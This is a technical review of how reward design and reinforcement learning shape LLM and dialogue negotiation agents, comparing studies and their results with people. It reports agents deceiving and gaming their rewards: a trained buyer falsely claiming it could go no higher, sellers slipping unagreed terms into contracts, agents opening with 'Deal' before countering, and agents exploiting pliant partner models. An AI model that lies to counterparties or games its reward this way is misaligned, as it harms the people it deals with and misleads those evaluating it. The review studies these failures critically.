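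The weakness is in the last part, which gives a utility of 0 both to an agent that walks away and to one that accepts a price beyond its own limit. For example, a seller might need at least $100 when the buyer can pay no more than $80. If the seller sends only valid commands and passes both checks, it receives 1.5 whether it walks away or sells for $80, a loss of $20. This choice is odd because Bergemann and colleagues' own definition of the game gives a deal beyond an agent's limit a utility of minus infinity.

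Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the reward cannot distinguish sensible walk-aways from bad acceptances, and that it biases training towards closing deals. The first claim follows from the formula. The second is plausible, because an agent that can't tell whether a price is acceptable never loses utility by accepting it and may gain some.

Their learning rule probably adds to the bias. They run the same negotiation eight times, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the spread of the rewards. Suppose seven attempts fail and one reaches a deal, with everything else equal. The division then cancels out the size of the gain, so the successful attempt is reinforced equally strongly whether it captured 5% or 95% of the available surplus.

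The results only partly fit this explanation. After reinforcement learning, the smaller of their two models accepted more bad deals as a seller, but the larger one, trained on the same reward, almost never accepted any. The reward did not discourage the mistake, but that alone did not cause it.

A no-deal reward of 0 also had different effects in different studies. Liu and colleagues' buyer at first became so demanding that talks deadlocked, while Bergemann and colleagues' models became more willing to settle. This is probably because they started with different strategies. The buyer had been opening close to its budget, so it had a lot to gain from pushing for a lower price. Most of Bergemann and colleagues' models had first learned from examples to hold out for good terms and were losing many feasible deals, so they had more to gain from closing.

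The designs compare as follows. For Bergemann and colleagues, the first four columns show only the utility part:

| Design | Best deal on the scale | Worst deal within the limits | No deal | Deal beyond own limit | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, price game | 1 | −1 | −1 | no explicit limit | no penalty |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | no limit in the reward | lose up to 0.05 |
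| Bergemann and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lose up to 1 |

Only Liu and colleagues' reward scores walking away below a good deal but above a bad one. Bergemann and colleagues suggest a similar fix for their own reward, an explicit penalty for breaking the reservation price.

### What the rewards leave out

None of these rewards depends on whether the agent told the truth, so they don't penalize lying. In the cologne example, the trained buyer had $56 to spend but offered $30 and told the seller "I can go no higher". It got the cologne at that price and earned 0.79. Before training, the same model truthfully gave $56 as its maximum, paid $56 and earned 0. Two transcripts cannot show that the lie caused the gain, since the trained buyer also opened at $10 instead of $50.

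A program could detect this lie if the record of moves were slightly fuller. The record already includes the budget and the $30 offer, but the buyer's move has the same code as any other offer, and the claim that $30 was the limit appears only in the text. If final offers had their own code, the program could compare the stated limit with the real one and deduct a penalty. It could also count requests for items that are worth nothing to the agent, though such requests are not always deceptive. Claims about the goods are harder to check because the program would need the text of the message and the advertisement. It could not check the buyer's story about a sick mother, because the game contains no facts about her.

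The rewards also leave out some of what the parties promise. In Bergemann and colleagues' system, an offer has a separate field for extras, but the utility formula counts only the price, so a seller can promise extras without lowering its score. Designers could fix this by assigning a value to each recorded extra and including it in the utility.

During Tabacof and Joglekar's training, a seller could earn a reward for terms the buyer had never agreed to. The seller could attach new terms to its acceptance, and the simulator added them to the contract before closing it. Later tests ignored such additions, but one seller trained at an unusually high learning rate still attached terms to 56% of its deal-closing acceptances. A program can catch added terms by comparing the final contract with the buyer's last offer.

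The partner's result is easy to compute in a simulation because the designers know both sides' values. The fairness reward used by He and colleagues includes it directly. Tabacof and Joglekar report the two sides' combined utility but do not reward it. For their two larger sellers at the lower learning rate, the buyer's loss was 88% and 93% of the seller's gain.

A designer could use the record of moves to penalize repeated offers, long talks or the partner quitting. But the record doesn't fully show how the partner experienced the talks, because a polite refusal and an insulting one can have the same code. Researchers have to ask people whether they felt badly treated, and they cannot ask a partner model.

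A negotiation's effects on reputation and later dealings can't be computed from its record alone. Each training dialogue ends with a deal or a failure, and the next begins with a partner that remembers nothing. This is also true in the market with several buyers, because each buyer sees only its own conversation, so the seller can make different claims to each one without being caught. For reputation to affect the reward, designers would have to let partners remember past deals or warn each other, and add up the agent's reward over a series of negotiations.

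## Training the move policy and testing it against people

The move policy learns to raise its deal utility by practicing in simulated negotiations. He and colleagues used much the same procedure as Lewis and colleagues had the year before:

1. Train a supervised model to imitate human dialogues.
2. Use one copy of it as the agent, and freeze a supervised model as the partner.
3. Give the two a scenario and let them negotiate until they reach a deal or fail.
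4. Compute the agent's reward and subtract the average reward so far.
5. Adjust the agent, leave the partner as it is, and go on to the next scenario.

He et al. ran 5,000 simulated dialogues and kept the version of the agent that earned the most on held-out scenarios. Lewis et al. ran 4,086 simulated dialogues. Both used somewhat fewer simulated dialogues than there were in the human dataset. The agent's partner receives no reward of its own, so it never learns from a bad deal.

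### One update worked through

The adjustment in step 5 follows the policy gradient rule:

θ ← θ + η Σ<sub>i</sub> (r − b) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>i−1</sub>, c)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, η for the step size, c for the scenario and a<sub>i</sub> for the agent's i-th choice. The reward is r, and b is the average reward so far, known as the baseline. The term with ∇ is the direction to change θ to make a<sub>i</sub> more likely.

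The formula printed in He and colleagues' paper has a minus sign where this one has a plus. With the minus, the agent would become less likely to repeat moves that had earned it more than usual. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the agents they trained learned to hold out for better prices.

Suppose the television buyer makes three moves: propose(150), counter(225) and accept. The set sells for $225, which is worth +0.20 to the buyer. If the buyer has been averaging −0.10, then r − b is 0.30, and all three moves get this weight. Suppose also that the policy has only two options at each turn, each with a probability of 50%, and that the step size is 1. The update then raises the probability of each chosen move to 57%, whereas with the minus sign it would fall to 43%.

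If the seller would have taken $210, counter(225) was a mistake, but its probability still rises as much as that of the other two moves. Other dialogues can correct this. If the buyer tries counter(210) in a similar conversation and gets the television at that price, the reward is 0.57 and the weight is 0.67, which raises the probability of a move from 50% to 66%. If the seller instead walks away after the buyer's first two moves, the weight is −0.90 and the probability of each move falls from 50% to 29%, even though the opening offer was sensible.

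A real network uses the same parameters in every situation, so its probabilities don't change this neatly. He and colleagues also used a step size of only 0.001. Their policy picks a move's intent and price separately, and the update gives both the same weight.

The baseline is especially useful in DealOrNoDeal, where no reward is below zero. Without it, a poor deal worth 2 points would make the moves that led to it more likely, and a failed negotiation worth 0 would change nothing. If the program first subtracts an average reward of 5 points, both results make the moves that led to them less likely.

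### Word-level training and rollouts

Lewis and colleagues applied the same rule to single words. Their agent reads its private values, writes a message word by word, reads the partner's answer and continues until one side ends the conversation. Each word the agent wrote then gets the weight

γ<sup>T−t</sup> (r − μ)

where μ is the average reward so far, T is the length of the dialogue, t is the position of the word and γ is 0.95. Words near the end therefore get more credit. In a typical dialogue of about 50 words, the first word gets roughly 8% of the weight of the last. This is a crude assumption, because an opening demand may influence the deal more than the closing "great, thanks". The word-level rule also spreads the credit over words like "would" and "the", which have no bearing on the bargain.

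Their other method, rollouts, needs no further training. Before each message, the agent samples 10 candidate messages from its own model. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, generating both sides' messages, and calculates its score each time. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score, so every message requires 50 simulated conversations. Because the agent doesn't know the partner's values, it has to guess the partner's replies from the conversation and its own values.

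Rollouts correct an imitator's tendency to accept offers too readily. There are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make another one, so an imitator tends to give each form of acceptance a high probability, even when holding out would score higher. But the simulations can also mislead. In the earlier division of three books, a hat and two balls, suppose the partner offers the first player the hat, worth 8 points. Asking for a ball as well scores 9 if the partner agrees and 0 if the talks collapse. With five simulations, the demand looks better than accepting only if the simulated partner agrees every time, because four agreements and one collapse average only 7.2.

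Suppose that partners really agree to this demand 70% of the time. It is then worth only 6.3 points on average, but all five simulations will succeed about 17% of the time. If three of the ten candidates are demands of this kind, there is about a 42% chance that at least one looks better than accepting. The agent picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. This happens even when the simulated partner is accurate, and the problem gets worse if that partner agrees more readily than people do.

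### What happened with people

He and colleagues tested their agents online by randomly pairing Mechanical Turk workers with an agent or another worker. The table leaves out the agents trained on fairness and length. The average reward is calculated from the published figures as the agreement rate times the utility, minus the share of negotiations that failed, because each failure counts as −1.

| Agent | Utility, price game | Agreement | Average reward | Points, DealOrNoDeal | Agreement |
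|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 | 5.5 | 78% |
| Acts, imitation only | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 | 5.2 | 67% |
| Acts, imitation plus rules | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Acts, trained on utility | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 | 3.3 | 38% |
| Words, imitation only | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 | 4.7 | 70% |
| Words, trained on utility | 1.00 | 31% | −0.38 | 2.9 | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the published utilities are averages over completed deals, which is very likely. If the act-level agent's average of 1.00 included failures at −1, its completed deals would have to average about 8 on a scale where 1 is the target price.

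The act-level agent scored far worse with people on its own training reward after reinforcement learning (−0.56) than before it (−0.11). It got its target price when it reached a deal, but nearly four out of five negotiations failed. The act-level agent that He and colleagues trained only to prolong conversations scored better on utility, at about −0.24. In DealOrNoDeal, where the averages appear to count failures as 0 points, reinforcement learning cut the act-level agent's score from 5.2 to 3.3. The word-level agent in the price game was an exception. Its average reward rose from −0.49 to −0.38 because the version trained by imitation had conceded so much that even a low agreement rate was an improvement.

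How bad this is depends on the penalty for a failed negotiation. With no penalty, the stubborn act-level agent averages 0.22 in the price game and the agent with rules averages 0.17. The agent with rules does better only if the penalty is more than about 0.09 on the utility scale. A seller with a queue of equally good buyers might therefore prefer the stubborn agent, but He and colleagues didn't train it for that situation.

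Lewis and colleagues tested their agents against the imitation model and against people on Mechanical Turk. They told the workers that their partners were human, and few seemed to realize they were negotiating with an agent.

| Agent | Points against the model | Agreement | Points with people | Agreement | Points per agreed deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
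| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The agent with both methods was the best of the four against the model, but with people its score fell from 8.3 to 4.6 and its agreement rate from 94% to 57%. It still outscored its human partners, who averaged 4.2. Both sides averaged more when people negotiated with the plain imitator, which scored 4.7 while its partners scored 5.8.

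These results don't fully support the paper's claims. The introduction says that agents trained by reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". This is true when only agreed deals are counted, but over all conversations the agent with reinforcement learning alone scored 4.3, below the imitator's 4.7. The abstract says that rollouts improve performance dramatically, but they added 1.9 points to the imitator's score against the model and only 0.5 with people. The agent that scored highest with people used rollouts without reinforcement learning.

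### Why the partner model gives in

He and colleagues blame their result on the partner model, which gives in to repeated demands that annoy people. In one of their published conversations, for example, the agent trained on length asks a human seller for a $60 fitness tracker at $36. The seller calls this far too low, and the agent asks for $36 twice more. When the seller says that $50 is the lowest possible price, the agent enters a formal offer of $36, and the sale falls through.

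Lewis and colleagues saw similar behavior. Their goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred zero points to giving in. Refusing loses points for the person as well as the agent, so a partner model that only maximized its own points would not reproduce these refusals either.

The imitation model accepts deals so readily partly because most of the human dialogues in DealOrNoDeal end in a deal, which leaves it few examples of people walking away. It is also trained to predict the next word, with no penalty for accepting a worthless deal. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* gives an example with two books, a hat and three balls. The trained agent demands the hat and all the balls, worth 8 points to it. The partner model values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at 0, but it answers "deal" and scores 0.

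*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem with using a fixed imitator. As the agent tries new tactics, the conversations become less like anything in the human data, so the partner has no good examples of how to respond and can't discourage an agent that keeps making the same unfair proposal. In the earlier calculation for the television buyer, insisting is worthwhile if it works more than about half the time. If the partner model gives in that often, insisting is the right policy in the simulation, and further training there only makes the agent better at insisting.

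Agents can also learn wording tricks that work on the model. Lewis and colleagues found that their agent sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that start this way usually come near the end, and the other side rarely keeps bargaining. The agent had probably learned that these words make a partner more likely to accept.

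Testing an agent only against its training partner can hide this kind of failure, but testing it against a copy of itself can reveal the failure without any people. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, the agent trained in the standard way averaged only 1.07 points out of 10 against its copy, because both kept repeating what they wanted. Newer systems face the same risk. Bergemann and colleagues warn that their agent may have learned tactics that work only against the single fixed opponent it trained with, and one of the sellers trained by Tabacof and Joglekar made most of its gains against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners.

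### Letting rules make the concessions

The hybrid policy described earlier avoids the problem because it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It copies people's sequence of intents and splits the difference on price. He and colleagues wrote its rules to reflect the common-sense idea that a small compromise is better than sticking to one price.

Most of its advantage over the stubborn agent comes from not having trained against the partner model. Compared with plain act-level imitation, the rules raised utility per deal from 0.06 to 0.23 but lowered agreement from 84% to 75%. The average rewards, −0.08 and −0.11, are too close to show that the rules helped overall. In DealOrNoDeal, both agents scored 5.2 points.

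Rules can also make an agent more stubborn. *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling* (Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, 2020) took a model trained to imitate human bargaining in CraigslistBargain and added a rule that it could accept only deals meeting 70% of its target. This agent reached a deal in 0.9% of dialogues with simulated partners. The designer still has to know how much the agent should concede, and people differ in how much they expect.

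### Practicing with less agreeable partners

Yang and colleagues wanted their agent to adapt to such differences. They wrote rules for seven kinds of partner, each with its own vocabulary and way of changing its price. The most aggressive kept the same price to the end and used stubborn language. The most cooperative started from the midpoint and gradually made concessions. The others were in between.

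With these partners, reinforcement learning made the act-level agent more willing to settle. Agreement rose from 0.9% for the agent with the 70% rule to 47% after training. He et al. had used a similar reward, but their agent's agreement rate with people fell from 84% to 22%. The two studies started from different agents and tested them on different partners, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the partners alone. But the results fit the view that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently make agents stubborn and that an agent learns whatever its practice partners reward.

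Yang and colleagues then added a model that predicts how the partner will react to each possible move. It works like a rollout that stops after one reply and uses a separate estimate of the resulting position's value. In one version, the agent first guesses which of the seven kinds of partner it is facing. After six of the partner's turns, it guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance.

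This version reached agreement in 56% of dialogues with the mixed group, 9 percentage points more than reinforcement learning alone. Most of the gain came from easier partners. Agreement rose from 57% to 88% with the cooperative type, but only from 42% to 44% with a more competitive type. All of these partners were programs, and the agent had practiced on the same seven types. The study doesn't show whether the method would recognize an annoyed person.

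*Be Selfish, But Wisely* used tests with people to measure the effect of the practice partner. The University of Southern California researchers trained six word-level agents for DealOrNoDeal, one for each combination of two rewards and three partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own points. The fair reward was the agent's own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two sides' points. In the division of books, hat and balls, the deal worth 8 and 7 earns the first player a fair reward of 7.25, and the deal worth 10 and 3 earns only 4.75. Unlike He and colleagues' fairness reward, which depends only on the gap, this reward also penalizes waste, so a deal worth 2 and 3 earns the first player only 1.25.

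The researchers trained the first two agents, one with each reward, against the usual imitator. They then froze these two and used them as partners for the other four. If a conversation reached 20 utterances, they ended it and gave both sides 0 points to simulate a walk-away. Each agent had nearly 16,000 training dialogues and then about 100 conversations with people hired through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Nobody could take part twice.

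| Reward | Practice partner | Talks without a deal | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | imitator | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | imitator | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 |

The first row shows the standard method. Replacing the imitator with a selfish partner halved the share of failed talks, although the agent still cared only about its own points. If both sides refused to compromise during practice, they reached the 20-utterance limit and earned nothing, so the agent had a reason to give way. A fair partner did not have this effect. In tests between agents, selfish agents that had practiced with the imitator or a fair partner tended to exploit fair agents, which suggests that a fair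 partner also gives in too easily.

The researchers consider the selfish agent with the selfish partner the best of the six, but the evidence is mixed. It earned slightly less per completed deal than the standard agent, 6.54 points against 6.96, but made up for this by closing more deals. The differences in the six agents' own points were not statistically significant. The clearer benefits were fewer failures and a better result for the other person. People also liked this agent more than the standard one, rating it 3.5 out of 5 instead of 2.9, though they rated the fair agents higher, at about 3.8 or 3.9.

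One of its conversations also ended in a deal that could have been better. The person valued only the single book, worth 10 points, and the agent valued the ball most. The person got the book and one hat, for 10 points, and the agent got the ball and two hats, for 7. The person's hat was worth nothing to them and would have given the agent another point, though the researchers present the deal as a good solution for both sides.

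The standard agent in this study failed to reach a deal with about 20% of people, compared with 33% for Lewis et al.'s agent, which was trained with the same reward and a similar method. The word-level version of He et al.'s agent, trained without the supervised updates that Lewis et al. mixed in, failed to reach a deal in 67% of talks. The platforms, payments and training details all differed, so agreement rates are more informative within a study than between studies.

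### Teaching the partner during training

Kwon and colleagues improved the partner as the agent learned, rather than choosing a tougher one in advance. Their act-level system for DealOrNoDeal finds conversations where the agent made a move to which the partner model assigned a very low probability. It sends the most unusual ones to an expert, who takes over the partner's side and finishes the negotiation. The system then adds these conversations to the training data and retrains the partner on them. If the agent starts repeating an unfair demand, the expert's replies can teach the partner to refuse it, so the demand stops working.

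Kwon and colleagues report higher rewards and more Pareto-optimal deals than with standard training, against both simulated partners and people. The method uses expert answers where the partner needs them, so it should require fewer answers than a large new dataset would. But in their experiments, the expert was another supervised model trained on better data. They suggest using people instead, and argue that these people would only need to look after their own interests, not be professional negotiators.

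A partner can resist without learning. The simulated seller used by Liu and colleagues has a fixed limit, its cost. After the deadlock described earlier, which lasted from the 12th to the 20th round of training, their buyer raised its opening offers and the share of completed deals recovered. An agent can learn from a fixed limit not to ask for the impossible, but it could learn to avoid rudeness or repetition only if the seller reacted to them.

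### Training both sides at once

If both negotiators learn, neither can rely on a partner that always gives in. Two agents that both refuse to compromise get no deal, so each has a reason to change. But each is learning to deal with a partner that keeps changing, which Xiao and Georgila compare to shooting at a moving target. The two may also settle on habits that work between them but mean little to a person. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because their agents' language drifted away from human language when both sides learned. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* also reports that training was unstable when the partner wasn't fixed.

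Act-level training with stored sentences prevents the language from drifting, but the moves can still become unlike a person's. In Xiao and Georgila's furniture task, two agents that learned together found the best arrangement in 82% of dialogues and needed about 26 actions, compared with 86% and about 31 actions for agents that had learned with a simulated user. Agents trained by one method worked well with agents trained by the other. But the task was cooperative, so neither side could gain by wearing the other down, and no people took part.

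Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, play 500 games of DealOrNoDeal. They kept the conversations that scored above average, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this for ten rounds. This method is cruder than policy gradient because it gives every above-average conversation the same weight and ignores the rest.

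With the usual reward, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against its own copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. It reached agreement in 96.4% of negotiations with its copy and 76.5% of those with people. Part of this gap arose because some people didn't read long messages to the end and then entered the wrong split. The model's score dropped much less between play against its copy and play with people than the score of Lewis and colleagues' strongest agent did.

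However, the model had mainly learned to play the game correctly. Before training, it often invented items or entered a division that didn't match the conversation. When talks with people ended in a deal, later versions scored no better than earlier ones. After training, only 49% of all talks with people produced a Pareto-optimal deal. A method that teaches little strategy can more easily avoid teaching stubbornness.

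Human examples still helped. After training on 300 successful human games, but before any practice against itself, Liao and colleagues' model scored 4.8 with people. Two rounds of practice raised its score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. This is little practice compared with the thousands of dialogues in the earlier studies, and the best stopping point may differ for other models.

They also tried a strictly competitive reward, the player's own points minus the other player's. The models learned to reach agreements with their copies, but in preliminary tests they routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The reward may partly explain this, because a failed negotiation was worth 0, and in any unequal deal one player got less than 0 and would have done better to refuse. CraigslistBargain also sets the two sides' prices directly against each other, but its reward of −1 for no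 deal gives both sides a reason to settle. The failure therefore doesn't prove that training both sides would fail in a price game.

The most direct way for an agent to learn what people will tolerate is to practice with people, an option Lewis and colleagues mention. At the 15 cents per dialogue they paid for their data, 5,000 dialogues would cost $750 before bonuses and fees. It would be harder to organize enough live partners for every training run, and each change to the reward would require a new run. Low pay would also affect what the agent learned. Kwon and colleagues point out that poorly designed payments encourage workers to choose short, easy negotiations, so an agent could still learn that people give in quickly, this time from workers who just wanted to finish the task.

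## Using a large language model with learned bargaining moves

The generator built by He and colleagues reused sentences that people had written about other goods. A large language model can write a new sentence for any product and any move, but that doesn't make it a good negotiator. Liu and colleagues found that untrained models playing the buyer often reveal their budget, exceed it or give in within a few turns.

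Researchers have added a learned strategy in two ways. Some leave the language model frozen (unchanged by training) and train a small move policy to give it instructions. Others train the language model itself and make it issue a typed move, a short command in a fixed format, alongside its prose.

### A small move policy over a frozen model

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained a buyer for CraigslistBargain. Their move policy, which they call a planner, is RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that here picks a category for the next move and writes no text. ChatGPT, in its June 2023 version, does the talking. A practice negotiation runs like this:

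1. The policy reads the conversation so far and picks one of 11 acts, such as asking a question, proposing a counter price or agreeing.
2. A lookup table turns the act into an instruction, such as "Please propose a new price or a new price range."
3. ChatGPT receives this instruction with the product description, the buyer's target price and the conversation, and writes one short sentence.
4. A second copy of ChatGPT, playing the seller, replies.
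5. A third copy judges whether the two have reached a deal. If not, the policy picks another act, for up to eight turns.
6. The policy gradient rule adjusts the policy. All three copies of ChatGPT stay as they were.

This policy uses more information than the one in the Stanford design because its input includes the words of the conversation as well as the acts. A request for free delivery can therefore influence its choice. However, its acts don't specify a price. When the television seller asks for $245, the policy can choose to make a counter-offer, but ChatGPT sets the amount, which could be $160 or $240.

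The reward is (L − P) / (L − T), where L is the listing price, T is the buyer's target and P is the final price, so the television at $225 earns 50 / 83, or 0.60. Deng and colleagues call this reward AI feedback, although no model grades how well the buyer negotiated. The third copy of ChatGPT only decides whether there was a deal and, if so, the price P used in the formula. It answers ten times, and Deng and colleagues count a deal only if all ten answers report one.

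Each turn that doesn't end the talks gets a reward of −0.1. A negotiation that runs out of turns gets the average of the ten answers, which is −1 if they all report no deal. That is worse than paying the full listing price, which gets 0. In the earlier calculation for the television buyer, insisting on the target price would be worthwhile only if it worked more than about 67% of the time, even without counting the penalty for extra turns, compared with about 50% under He and colleagues' utility reward.

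Deng and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the acts in about 3,000 human dialogues, and then ran 1,000 simulated ones. (The formula they print for the update has the same wrong minus sign as the one in He and colleagues' paper.) They tested it on 188 new cases against the ChatGPT seller. The last column here is calculated from their figures, which count a failed negotiation as 0:

| Buyer | Deals | Average score | Score per completed deal |
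|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with no policy | 38% | 0.159 | 0.41 |
| Policy trained by imitation only | 66% | 0.228 | 0.34 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement only | 62% | 0.335 | 0.54 |
| Policy trained by both | 61% | 0.338 | 0.55 |

When trained only by imitation, the policy made ChatGPT much more likely to reach a deal, but at worse prices. Reinforcement learning then improved the prices. For the television, the change from 0.34 to 0.55 would lower the average price from about $247 to $229. The imitation stage was almost unnecessary, since reinforcement learning alone gave nearly the same result.

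The agreement rate fell by only 5 percentage points, or ten negotiations out of 188. The rate for He et al.'s act-level agent had fallen far more when it negotiated with people. But Deng et al. tested their buyer against the same simulated seller it had practiced with, and Lewis et al.'s agents also kept reaching deals under those conditions. No people bargained with the trained buyer, but annotators read 100 of the conversations from this game and one other and mostly preferred its replies to those of three rival systems.

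The frozen model also affects how the buyer bargains. When Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT as the speaker with Vicuna or Llama 2, both open models, the buyer got better prices but fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT compromises more readily, and can do so because the chosen act doesn't fix a price.

Using a language model to detect deals makes the reward less reliable too. The judge's verdicts scored 93.7 out of 100 against human labels, on a measure that penalizes both missed deals and false ones. When Deng and colleagues based the reward on one answer from the judge instead of ten, the trained buyer's score dropped from 0.338 to 0.262. An agent might also learn to produce conversations that the judge wrongly classifies as deals, though Deng and colleagues don't report this happening.

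All these figures come from language models that are years out of date, so they are better evidence of how well the training method works than of what such a buyer could achieve today. Bergemann and colleagues mention a related system from 2024, Dialogue Action Tokens, in which planning signals guide a frozen Llama model through a negotiation.

### A planner that nobody trained

A designer can also have a language model choose the moves. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. It has the familiar three parts, but none of them learns from the outcome of a negotiation.

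A language model first works out the buyer's latest price, even when the offer is indirect, such as "How about a 20% discount?" A second prompt has the model consider what the buyer might do next and then choose one of seven actions. If the action needs a price, a small program draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. The system also randomly picks one of seven "language skills", such as stressing quality, offering free shipping or warning that the item may soon sell out. A language model then writes the reply.

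This gives the designer control over the numbers that Deng and colleagues left to ChatGPT. The designer has less control over the wording, because the random choice of skill doesn't depend on whether the seller is willing to pay for shipping or whether anyone else wants the item.

Kong and colleagues added the components to a plain language model one at a time, with GPT-4o judging which conversations ended in a deal:

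| System | Deals | Price score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55% | 0.048 |
| With planned actions | 56% | 0.113 |
| With language skills | 60% | 0.096 |
| With anticipation of the buyer | 61% | 0.117 |
| With the price extractor | 68% | 0.149 |
| With everything | 69% | 0.154 |

The price score is 0 if the seller gets the lowest acceptable price and 1 if the seller gets the asking price. The formula rises with the sale price, although Kong and colleagues write that a higher score favors the buyer. Almost all of the improvement came from reading the buyer's offer correctly. Planning the action raised the price score but barely changed the number of deals.

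Kong and colleagues report that thousands of sellers on Xianyu have tried the system, and conclude that it helps sellers make more deals. They don't report any sales figures from the site, so this conclusion is based on GPT-4o's verdicts.

### Making a trained model state its move

A price mentioned in ordinary prose may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about what similar goods cost. Bergemann and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason to separate offers from messages. In their simulator, making an offer, answering one and sending a message are separate commands.

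Liu and colleagues ask for a reply made up of private reasoning, a short message and an action. The buyer can offer a price, reject, accept the seller's last offer or quit. The sellers trained by Tabacof and Joglekar write two or three sentences, then either make a counter-offer or accept. In all three systems, a single language model chooses the move, sets the terms and writes the prose, and training changes all of these together.

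A program can read the typed move directly, so the system can compute the reward without a parser or a judge. Typed moves can also include terms that He and colleagues' acts left out. In a car sale published by Tabacof and Joglekar, the buyer offers $40,000 with a premium interior, and the seller agrees to the price if the deal includes a service plan and accessories. In this system, a counter-offer can add such terms to a running contract that both sides see, and the terms then count toward the reward.

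The prose and the typed move can differ. In the cologne sale from Liu and colleagues' paper, the seller writes that it can't go below $30 and later suggests meeting at $35, but it labels both turns as plain rejections. Anyone who studied only the typed moves would therefore see no price from the seller until the seller accepts the buyer's $30. The buyer still saw the seller's figures because it also reads the messages.

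### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as a buyer, with a copy of the same model playing the seller. The buyer practiced on 802 products from Amazon, without human dialogues to imitate. Each training step used 64 products with eight negotiations each, so 60 steps make about 30,700 negotiations.

Its behavior went through four phases, including the deadlock described earlier:

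| Training steps | Opening offers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | fall sharply from close to the budget | still high at first |
| 12–20 | reach a low point | falls to its lowest level, with long deadlocked talks |
| 20–30 | rise slightly | recovers |
| 30–60 | fall again | stays at about 90% |

The buyer's reward on 128 products not seen in training rose from 0.01 before training to 0.77 afterwards. The buyer reached a deal in 92% of cases where one was possible, up from 73%. In completed deals, its share of the bargaining range rose from 24% to 84%. It also almost stopped offering more than its budget, which it had done in 10% of negotiations before training.

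The strongest untrained buyer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, reached just as many deals but earned a reward of only 0.40. Liu and colleagues conclude that training can matter more than size. The result supports this for a narrow task, but the comparison is uneven because their buyer had practiced tens of thousands of times against the same seller, while GPT-5.4 had only a page of instructions.

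A better test is to use a seller that the buyer did not train with. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 and its agreement rate to 75%. Its reward was still higher than that of GPT-5.4 as the buyer, which got 0.18 but reached a deal in 91% of cases. About half of the trained buyer's reward therefore depended on the seller used in training, but the training also helped against a different model.

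For this test, Liu and colleagues report 0.41 as both the average reward and the buyer's share of the range in completed deals. The two can't be equal, because 25% of negotiations fail and a failed negotiation earns 0, so one of the figures must be wrong or follow a different definition. If 0.41 is the share per completed deal, the average reward is about 0.31. The same correction lowers GPT-5.4's reward to about 0.17, so the trained buyer still earns more.

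Liu and colleagues also told the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge. The trained buyer earned 0.70 against the begging seller, 0.50 against the insulting one and 0.12 against the stubborn one. It reached a deal with the stubborn seller 40% of the time, while no untrained buyer did so more than about 8% of the time. These sellers were the familiar Qwen model with an extra paragraph of instructions, so the results show how well the buyer resists pressure more than how well it adapts to a new partner.

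### Did the words or the prices do it?

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase of training to "advanced persuasion". They argue that the buyer must have become better at persuading the seller, because its opening offers fell again without causing another deadlock. They add that conversations grew longer as the buyer kept trying to persuade the seller.

The evidence for this is weak. An appendix to the same paper separates the products by whether a deal was possible. Where one was, conversations were longest around step 20, then became shorter and leveled off. They stayed long only where no acceptable price existed, and in those cases talking the seller down couldn't have produced a good deal.

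Prices alone could also explain the last phase. A buyer that has learned how far to raise its second and third offers can make a lower first one. In the cologne sale, the seller named its minimum in its first reply, in response to the opening offer and a single remark about a tight budget. The buyer paid exactly that minimum, though its later messages may have helped to hold the seller to it.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the trained buyer's typed moves and replacing its messages with neutral ones, such as a bare statement of each offer. If the buyer still earned 0.77, the persuasion would be unnecessary. They could also let the trained model write the messages while the untrained one sets the prices. Liu and colleagues report neither test. Bergemann and colleagues' simulator would make the first test easy, because its agents send messages and offers by separate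 commands, but their results don't include that test.

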